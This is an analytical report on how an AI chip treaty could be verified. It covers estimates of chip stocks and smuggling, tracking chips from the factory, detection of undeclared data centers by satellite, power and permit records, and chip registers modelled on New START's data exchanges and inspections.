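An inspector who knows that Microsoft owns a chip can't tell from that whether it is in Virginia or Ireland. Epoch AI says its ownership data don't cover location, and that American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad. When OpenAI or another AI company rents computing power, Epoch AI counts the chips as the cloud provider's, so the data don't identify the user either. Ownership can also be ambiguous, because outside investors sometimes own part of a data center.

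For this reason, the 15.7 million can't be used as the value for "chips verified at declared sites". That term is zero today because no treaty inspector has counted any chips. The nearest public substitute is the share of computing power that Epoch AI has found at identifiable sites. This share was 15 percent in the data Koopmanschap and Barten used and 44 percent by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

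Koopmanschap and Barten use their figure of about a million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit holds only if every known owner is honest about where its chips are. A government that wanted a secret data center could take chips from a well-known domestic company, and Epoch AI's count would still list them under that company's name. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American officials would also worry about the 1.12 million chips attributed to China, which Epoch AI doesn't break down by company.

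Import records give more detail about where chips are. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that, since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. These estimates are precise enough to compare countries, but inspectors can't use them to find individual data centers.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

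Some of the chips listed under other owners have probably gone to China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One half of the estimate starts from court cases and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived, but other passages suggest at least half of the total did, so Epoch AI's model counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

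In the other large case, a chip balance can be done for one company, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, by comparing the GPUs it imported with those found at its sites. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia had found equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 might be in storage or with a lawful buyer. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that it smuggled none.

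Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, which draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected. Very little evidence supports any particular detection rate, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 60 percent and 1.5 million at a rate of 10 percent.

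The second half of the estimate is based on sellers inside China. It multiplies the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each handles in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the cases.

The two estimates agree, which is reassuring, but they rely partly on the same cases and news reports. Averaging them also produces a narrower range than either has alone, so the real uncertainty may be wider than Epoch AI's interval.

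Earlier estimates are similar. Using a model of known cases, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS.

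Smuggling moves chips from one owner to another without changing the world total, since Nvidia has already counted them as sold. The table assumes that all the smuggled chips came from the 3.36 million under other owners, and gives figures in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Left with other owners | Held in China, legally or not | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
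| None | 3.36 | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| 0.29 | 3.07 | 1.41 | 7.0% |
| 0.66 | 2.70 | 1.78 | 8.8% |
| 1.6 | 1.76 | 2.72 | 13.5% |

Under the middle estimate, China's share is close to the 10 percent in the import data, although the two sources measure different things and may cover different periods. Under the high estimate, smuggled chips alone would exceed the one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

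### Tracking chips from the factory

Officials would need far fewer estimates for chips they had tracked since the factory. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs, includes a directory of chip owners. The directory would track chips from manufacture through each change of owner, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Scher and Thiergart's verification methods also include factory inspections, production tracking and a register of chip locations.

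A packaging plant might report the serial numbers of 50,000 new chips and the designer that ordered them. When the designer sold 8,000 of the chips to a server maker, both companies would confirm the transfer. The server maker and its customer would do the same for the next sale. If a buyer never confirmed, the seller would remain responsible for the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten would combine tracking with two other controls. Officials would normally refuse transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment to places outside the agreement, and would halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. The two consider this technically sufficient today because so few companies make the essential parts. They also think secret factories for the most advanced chips aren't yet feasible, because such plants are too large and complex. If new chips were controlled this way, inspectors would need to search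 for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

That first search is the hard part, because a directory that begins in 2027 can't reliably account for chips sold in 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the older chips will make up 40 percent of it after one year of tracking, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. They also wear out or become obsolete, and Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years. But a cheat needs only a small share of the world's chips, since a thousand old H100s that never entered the directory would be enough for a training run that the draft treaty forbids.

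Resale is another weakness. The first buyer of a new chip is usually a sizeable company with accounts and a reputation, while the third might be a broker with a few dozen chips. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips in China, where selling them isn't illegal. Those sellers would have no reason to report a sale to a foreign directory. A factory record would at least show the last owner who reported, giving investigators a starting point.

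China's own chip production is mostly outside the supply chain that makes chips easy to track elsewhere. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory. But if Nvidia produced 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4 percent would still be 600,000, nearly as many as smugglers are thought to have brought into China by the end of 2025.

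There is also little public evidence on these chips. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, publishes how many units it makes and sells across all its products, but Epoch AI has to rely on other analysts' estimates for Huawei. An agreement that included China would therefore need inspectors at the factories that supply Huawei as well as at TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic controls.

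## Finding data centers that were not declared

Inspectors might learn from the chip balance that 4,000 chips are missing from a country's declaration, but not where those chips are. If someone has installed them, they are in a building that draws electricity, gives off heat and probably has staff. Satellites, power companies, permit offices and employees can supply evidence of such a building. How useful the evidence is depends mostly on the building's size.

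### Satellite and thermal images

Analysts can't see chips from space, so they look for the equipment that chips need. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for surveying AI data centers lists three features that together set a modern AI data center apart from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Counting the fans on the cooling units takes images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have ten-meter pixels, which are enough to show that someone has cleared a field or finished a roof.

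Satellite images are useful for checking a company's claims about a known site. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that even the foundations were unfinished earlier that month, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also first promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

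The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding unknown sites, because a data center can look like many other large buildings. Epoch AI has found sites this way, but usually when it already had a small area to search. Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, looked for freshly cleared land there, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

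Searching a whole country would cost much more. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. One complete set for a country the size of Malaysia, about 330,000 square kilometers, would cost about $5 million at the lowest price and nearly $100 million at $300 per square kilometer. A government could afford that, but it would have to buy new images regularly, and clouds would hide some of the ground each time.

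Even a clear satellite image doesn't establish what a building is used for. Scher and Thiergart think such images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show the chips inside a building, but finds the visible equipment good enough for rough estimates of capacity.

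Heat sensors can help show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run, and need cooling, around the clock. Older thermal images, such as those from the Landsat satellites, have a resolution of around 100 meters, according to SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space*. SatVu sells images at 3.5 meters and launched a second satellite in March 2026. Drones can get closer than satellites. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt unit with a reported start date of October 2025. A drone survey found cooling equipment all over its roof, but the equipment was cold, so the unit wasn't running yet. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither account measures how often the method is wrong.

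A warm building isn't necessarily an AI data center. One of the clearest thermal images so far, described in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, shows a 700-megawatt site that mines cryptocurrency.

### Electricity records, permits and people

Power companies know how much electricity each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, while a large AI data center draws a high and fairly steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, which few customers reach. Those that do include factories that run around the clock and cryptocurrency mines. US energy officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 0.1 megawatts, which does not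 stand out among the loads of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Outsiders usually can't get grid records without the power company's help. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would give power figures to its government, but foreign inspectors would still have to ask for them. If a site generates some of its own electricity, it uses more than the grid records show.

Building permits are easier to obtain, at least in the United States. Data centers there normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and it may include blueprints, the address and the owner. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak power, although Epoch AI finds that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centers. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* points out that no public list of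 planned sites exists and that developers often work through holding companies whose names don't reveal who owns them, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Many governments don't publish permits at all. Permits are also less useful for identifying small data centers, because a permit for two generators could just as well belong to a hospital.

Permits describe what an owner plans or has permission to do, so they need checking against images. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the permits available in 2024 were for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

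Company documents sometimes give the number of chips at a site. The developer Crusoe's 2024 impact report, for example, gives the power capacity and number of GPUs for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. But companies tend to publicize projects they are proud of, which probably won't include a site the owner left out of a declaration. Baker and colleagues note that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips, so a chiller manufacturer's sales records might point to a site missing from the chip records.

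Employees and builders may know what is inside a building that looks ordinary from the street. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include whistleblower protection, and six include satellites. Tips can reveal even sites that use little power, since a single technician can report a room with 50 chips. But a small site has fewer technicians who could come forward. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, but a credible one might be enough to justify a challenge inspection.

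### How Epoch AI surveys data centers

Epoch AI combines most of these sources, but not private electricity records, in a public survey it launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. The survey now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, meaning power for the computing equipment alone.

The search for a site starts with a lead from the news, a company announcement, a commercial database or social media. Analysts then look for the site in satellite images. If that fails, they use AI tools to search permit databases and other documents for an address. Once they have the exact location, they follow the construction over time and identify the type and number of cooling units. The cooling equipment gives a first estimate of power:

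IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling system removes from power supplies and lights. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Their nominal water flow, listed in a permit document, converts to about 212 megawatts. If the overhead is between 1 and 1.2, the computers in the building can draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

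The next formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × allowance for other equipment)

Epoch AI sets the allowance for processors, memory, networking and other hardware around the AI chips at 1.74 for many servers. Analysts rarely know the chip type, so they infer it from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For the whole Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents across four types of TPU.

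Analysts must also judge whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* points to cars parked at the entrances of Meta's Eagle Mountain data center and to colored smears on its cooling fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture.

Analysts then compare the estimate with any other evidence. Six sources for the Abilene site put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. When new evidence arrives, they revise the entry and record the change in a public log, so anyone who relied on the earlier figure can see what changed and when. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that on November 6, 2026, they cut their estimate for Huawei's Horinger data center in China from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents and from 184 to 170 megawatts. They had reduced their count of one Huawei chip and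 added an older model.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means a true value between 71 and 140 megawatts. Its model of cooling capacity was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI could learn the actual capacity. In other cases, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. These tests slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

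The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them, even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The survey's coverage of the world's AI computing power has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten used a figure of 15 percent in July 2026, but it was already out of date, since *Largest AI Data Center*, a reposted Epoch AI analysis, gives 26 percent for March 31. By December 3, the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so the survey may be missing between 21 and 70 percent.

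Most of the data centers Epoch AI misses probably aren't secret, because it looks for the largest sites first, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has concentrated on the United States. It warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

### Estimating chips from electricity use

Suppose a power company reports that a data center drew an average of 100 megawatts last month, and nobody outside knows which chips it contains. The table shows how to estimate the number of chips from that power draw.

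| Step | Fewest chips | Middle | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average draw as a share of capacity | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Full capacity of the site | 125 MW | 143 MW | 167 MW |
| Total power relative to IT power | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IT power | 83 MW | 110 MW | 139 MW |
| Power rating of one chip | 1,200 W | 950 W | 700 W |
| Allowance for other equipment | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Number of chips | 33,000 | 61,000 | 117,000 |

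The ranges for average draw and for cooling and other overhead come from Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1.3 as the typical ratio of total to IT power. The chip ratings are 700 watts for an H100 and 1,200 watts for a B200 in Nvidia's densest racks. The allowance for other equipment runs from slightly below Epoch AI's 1.74 to slightly above the value of about 2 implied by an eight-chip H100 server.

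The highest estimate is three and a half times the lowest, but every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either extreme, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the number is more likely to be between about 43,000 and 86,000.

The chip rating affects the estimate most. An inspector who learned that the site uses only B200s could narrow the full range to 33,000 to 68,000 chips. If the site used only H100s, the range would be 57,000 to 117,000. Each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the B200 site would have the higher range in H100-equivalents, at 76,000 to 157,000.

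Epoch AI's own entries vary even more. Its figures imply 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent at Abilene and 2.1 at Huawei's Horinger site. A megawatt of Huawei's chips therefore provides much less computing power than a megawatt of Nvidia's newest ones. An inspector who applied the Abilene figure to Horinger would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

An estimate this rough can still reveal large discrepancies. If the operator of the 100-megawatt site had declared 55,000 chips, the declaration would be consistent with the power record. If the operator had declared only 10,000, it would have to explain what else was using the electricity. But 1,000 undeclared chips would account for only about 1.6 megawatts of the average draw, far too little to notice with this method.

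### Older and broader lists

Epoch AI's current survey is organized by site, whereas the dataset of AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025 is organized by cluster. Epoch AI maintains the older one as the GPU clusters dataset, which tracks performance, hardware type, location, and estimated cost and power draw, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It included the Abilene site before the new survey began. The April 2025 version is of little use for finding chips today. If the world's stock has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, even a complete list from that month would cover only about a fifth of the chips that exist at the end of 2026.

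A third dataset covers countries that the other two largely neglect. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for data center projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 in 123 of them. They began with an AI search tool, then read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

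Some projects in this dataset are only plans, and others cover several facilities. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which account for 36 percent of the money. They also warn of gaps in the data for China and other countries that report little about their computing.

Because few projects publish the number of chips, the dataset uses investment as a proxy for computing power. This proxy is unreliable for any single site. By Epoch AI's cost model, $1 billion would pay for either a fully equipped AI data center of about 26 megawatts or just the land and buildings for one of 83 megawatts, and a press release may not specify whether the investment includes computers. The dataset is therefore more useful as a list of places to check with satellite images than as an estimate of the computing power at each one.

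### The smallest site that outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible signs of a data center change with its size, assuming the owner isn't trying to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | How many similar sites exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this small | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide |
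| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 data centers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial power customers |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters, only 3 percent have a cooling tower, so a row of them on a building this small would attract attention. A container holding 100 H100-equivalents needs only packaged air-conditioning, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that detection gets much harder below this size.

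Koopmanschap and Barten base part of their evidence on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. They report that it identified every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

These results fit the analysis of cooling equipment, but they don't establish a limit at 10 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognized half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

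Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites they tested the program on. If there were 20, a perfect score would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a program that misses up to 14 percent of such sites. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 buildings, analysts would have a thousand false alarms to investigate. A test like this also needs data centers whose locations are public, and those may be easier to recognize than undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that someone who tried harder might find smaller sites.

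A limit in megawatts will also allow more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow from 237 to 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, and its computing power to rise from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency expected in 2028, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit on undeclared capacity far below what satellites can reliably detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has more than 600 times the capacity that owners may keep undeclared. A site with 1,000, which satellites could easily miss, has more than 60 times the limit.

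Deliberate concealment weakens all of these signals. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain. Outside evidence also reveals little about the inside of a registered data center. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check its design, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters.

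### What intelligence agencies could add

Government agencies have sources that public researchers lack. They can intercept communications, recruit informants and compare the results with satellite images that they don't have to buy one at a time. Scher and Thiergart note that techniques for detecting underground construction are already in use and could help find hidden data centers.

Public information doesn't show how much smaller a site these agencies could find. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents applies to open research, and a well-equipped agency might do considerably better. It might do little better at the smallest sizes, where the building looks like its neighbors and only a few people know what is inside.

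Secret evidence is awkward to use in an international agreement because an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it got the evidence, and the accused government could then dismiss the claim as invented. A commercial satellite image avoids some of this difficulty, since anyone can buy the same image. An agency could use its own sources to identify a suspicious building, then buy an image that its government can show to others when requesting an inspection.

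## Updating the register between inspections

A register of AI chips starts going out of date as soon as inspectors leave, because operators keep buying, moving and replacing hardware. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has rules for most, but not all, of the changes in a chip's life.

### From the factory to the shredder

Under Article VI of the draft, officials would track every new AI chip from production until someone installs it in a declared facility. From then on, Article V would require each state to send an accurate, updated register at least every 90 days to the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the treaty's inspections. A state must also give at least 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, at home or abroad. The transfer can't go ahead until the technical body approves it, and inspectors must have the chance to watch. For transfers abroad, the sending and receiving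 states must also agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body.

The table applies these rules to the life of one H100. The last column includes some evidence that the draft doesn't mention but inspectors could ask for.

| Event | What changes in the record | When the state reports it | What can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Location | 14 days before | Factory's list of serial numbers, buyer's receipt |
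| Installation | Cluster and connections | In the next 90-day update | A visit, or a signed message from the chip |
| Move to another site | Location | 14 days before | Inspectors on the spot, custody records, counts at both ends |
| Emergency move | Location | As soon as practicable | A later check by the technical body |
| Failure | Nothing, since the chip still counts as working | No separate report | A test of the chip |
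| Repair elsewhere | Location, and the serial number if the shop sends a replacement | 14 days before | Repair shop's receipt |
| Resale without a move | Owner, if the register lists one | Before the sale, with no set deadline | Confirmation from buyer and seller |
| Destruction | The chip leaves the count | Before, with a certificate afterwards | Officials who watch it happen |

The draft doesn't define "transfer". Moving a server to another hall in the same building probably isn't one, but sending a faulty chip to a repair shop probably is. The rule has no minimum size, so an operator would have to wait at least two weeks before sending off even a single chip. The operator would probably collect failed chips in a locked cage and ship them once a month.

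The register doesn't have to name a chip's owner, so a chip that stays in its rack can be resold without any change to its entry. Article VI partly makes up for this by allowing sales only if the technical body authorizes and tracks them. The body would normally approve sales within the coalition.

A 14-day notice also describes a planned transfer, which may differ from the actual one. If an operator announces a transfer of 500 chips but ships 480, the register will be wrong by 20 chips for both sites. The technical body may demand custody records, but emergency moves are the only transfers that Article V explicitly requires it to check against what was reported. A simple fix would be to require the receiving site to confirm the serial numbers within a few days.

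The rules for destruction are the strictest, since broken, surplus and decommissioned chips all stay in the count until officials certify their destruction. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision and by approved methods, and the state then submits a destruction certificate. The draft leaves the list of approved methods to a future annex. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission, because a repairer could otherwise build a working server from the good parts of several scrapped ones.

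### Why the register needs both reports and notices

The 90-day register is a periodic report of everything an operator holds on one date. It limits how old the data can be, but chips can leave the day after one report and return before the next. A thousand H100s would need to be away for only 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

An event notice, such as the 14-day notice of a transfer, reveals a move of this kind only if the operator sends it. If no notice arrives for a month, officials can't tell whether nothing moved or somebody failed to report a move. Mistakes also remain in the running total until someone compares it with a new count. If a site sends 200 notices a year and 2 percent contain a wrong number, four errors enter the register each year.

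With both kinds of data, officials can do a simple check:

expected chips on site = chips in the last report + arrivals − departures − certified destructions

If the next periodic report doesn't match the expected number, either a notice is missing or someone has miscounted. This check works only if the operator counts its hardware for each report. If the operator just adds up its own notices, the totals will always match, regardless of what hardware is on site.

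### How New START kept its data current

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used both methods. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, describes the timetable. Each side had 45 days from the day the treaty came into force to hand over a complete set of data, accurate as of that day. It then updated all the data every six months and had 30 days after each period ended to deliver the update.

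Between these updates, each side had to report most changes within five days. For example, when a crew took a missile out of its launcher for maintenance, both changed from "deployed" to "non-deployed", and that side had to notify the other. Each side also had to give at least 48 hours' warning before a solid-fueled missile left its factory, so that the other could watch by satellite. The AI draft requires permission and more warning for a move, but it has no equivalent of the five-day report afterwards.

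The *New START Annex on Notifications* includes a form for reporting changes, with fields for the item's type, location and unique identifier, the change in number, the new total and the date. The recipient can compare the new total with its own figure and notice that an earlier message never arrived. The U.S. Defense Department's copy of the annex requires countries to use the standard formats and fill in every field not marked "If Applicable". A notice about chips could use nearly the same form.

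A unique identifier lets the recipient follow a particular missile instead of only comparing totals. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines the identifier used under the earlier START I treaty as a non-repeating production number that the inspected country applied with its own technology. For chips, the manufacturer's serial number could serve the same purpose.

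A chip register could borrow two other New START rules. The first gave missiles and mobile launchers at most 30 days in transit between declared sites, while the AI draft sets no such limit for chips. Under the second, a bomber visiting another airfield was still "based" at its home airfield, but its "location" changed. If the register listed both a base and a location for a chip in a repair shop, officials would be less likely to lose track of it or count it twice.

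Under New START, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year to check its data. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted. They could check recent notices as well as the last six-monthly update. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* of 2012 reports that the two countries had exchanged more than 2,300 notices and carried out 46 inspections, or about 50 notices for each inspection. Most entries therefore went unchecked, but neither side could know in advance which missile the other's inspectors would choose.

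### What happened when inspections and data stopped

The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the United States and Russia agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. They kept exchanging data and notices, so for nearly three years each received current figures that it couldn't check on site. In August 2022, Russia told the United States that it was closing its facilities to inspectors. It argued that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*.

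On February 28, 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending data and notices. In response, the United States withheld its March 1 data update and, from June 1, its notices, including those on missile and launcher locations. Within about three months, one country's decision had led both to lose data from the other. *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (Reuters, 2023) adds that Washington also stopped sharing flight data from its missile launches.

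The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states that, without the six-monthly data, American officials had no "Treaty baseline" for judging the number of deployed Russian warheads. They had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit for part of the year. They also couldn't give details of any Russian reductions.

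The warhead count was already a weakness before 2023, because the five-day rule didn't cover it and satellites couldn't replace the declarations and inspections. The U.S. State Department concedes that restoring both would still have left some uncertainty. Losing a chip register would probably have a similar effect. Outside evidence would still show a new data center with 100,000 chips, but not the removal of 1,000 chips from an old one.

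New START expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later, Russian officials said Russia would respect the main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). That promise is not backed by data exchanges or inspections. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* points out that the annual American compliance reports ended too, leaving Congress and the public with less information. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing a replacement. In November, Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization still expressed regret that the limits had not stayed in place, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

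### Seals, cameras and gates

Inspectors can sometimes confirm that a chip count is still valid without recounting. Scher and Thiergart want security cameras in data centers mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. As long as the camera record has no gaps, inspectors have what arms-control specialists call continuity of knowledge, and the last count still holds.

In a hall that technicians need to enter regularly, inspectors could seal each rack separately. A data center with 100,000 H100s might have 3,125 racks of four servers each. If technicians opened 150 racks in a quarter and logged every broken seal, inspectors would have to recount only the 600 servers in those racks, not all 12,500. At ten minutes per server, that would take 100 hours instead of about 2,100.

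Cameras at doors and loading docks can record what enters and leaves without capturing anyone's screen. But somebody has to compare the recordings with the transfer notices, or a recorded theft may go unnoticed for months.

Inspectors can also monitor a site from its perimeter. At the missile factories covered by the INF Treaty, they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and in some cases x-ray them, but they couldn't enter the trucks or the factory. A similar arrangement might be acceptable at a military data center whose interior is secret. It would be less reliable for chips because a person can carry one out in a backpack, so the guards at the gate would have to search bags as well as trucks.

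The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international agencies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. Remote monitoring would probably suit large data centers too, though each government would first need to confirm that the equipment wasn't also collecting secrets.

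### What to recount after a gap

How much inspectors need to recount depends on what someone could have moved during a gap in monitoring. If a seal on a crate of spares breaks, they can recount that crate. If a dock camera fails overnight, they have to check a random sample of everything that could have left through that dock.

If all data stop for months, as they did under New START, the state would have to make a fresh declaration, and inspectors would have to repeat the baseline inspection rather than check a few samples. They would also have to compare the results with production and sales records for the missing months, since new chips might have gone straight to an undeclared site.

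A recount can establish which chips are at a site now, but not where they were between inspections. Inspectors may find the same 10,000 serial numbers in the same racks without being able to tell whether 1,000 of those chips spent a month somewhere else.

### Two quarters at one site

The table shows the register of an imaginary data center in the first half of 2027. Inspectors have verified 8,000 H100s there, with eight in each server. The notices follow the draft treaty's rules.

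| Date | Event | Notice to the technical body | Change | Chips on site, according to the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Verified baseline count | – | – | 8,000 |
| January 20 | 200 new servers arrive | January 4 | +1,600 | 9,600 |
| February 25 | 100 servers leave for a sister site | February 8 | −800 | 8,800 |
| March 31 | First 90-day update | Full register | 0 | 8,800 |
| April 14 | A cooling leak breaks 240 chips in 30 servers | None required | 0 | 8,800 |
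| May 20 | Ten of the broken servers go to a repair shop | May 4 | −80 | 8,720 |
| June 8 | Officials watch the destruction of 12 more | Arranged beforehand, then a certificate | −96 | 8,624 |
| June 28 | Second 90-day update | Full register | 0 | 8,624 |

The other eight broken servers are in a locked cage, and the register still includes their 64 chips. It also still includes the 80 chips at the repair shop, now listed under the shop's address.

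On July 5, inspectors scan every chip in the building and find 8,600, which is 24 fewer than the register lists. A random sample of 300 chips would have had only about a 57 percent chance of revealing that any were missing. The operator's June report had exactly matched the expected total because its staff added up the notices instead of scanning the racks.

The inspectors look up the 24 missing serial numbers. Sixteen belong to two servers that should be in the cage. The repair shop's receipt lists 96 chips instead of 80 because someone loaded two extra servers in May. That was technically an unapproved transfer, but the officials can find the chips at the shop and correct both entries.

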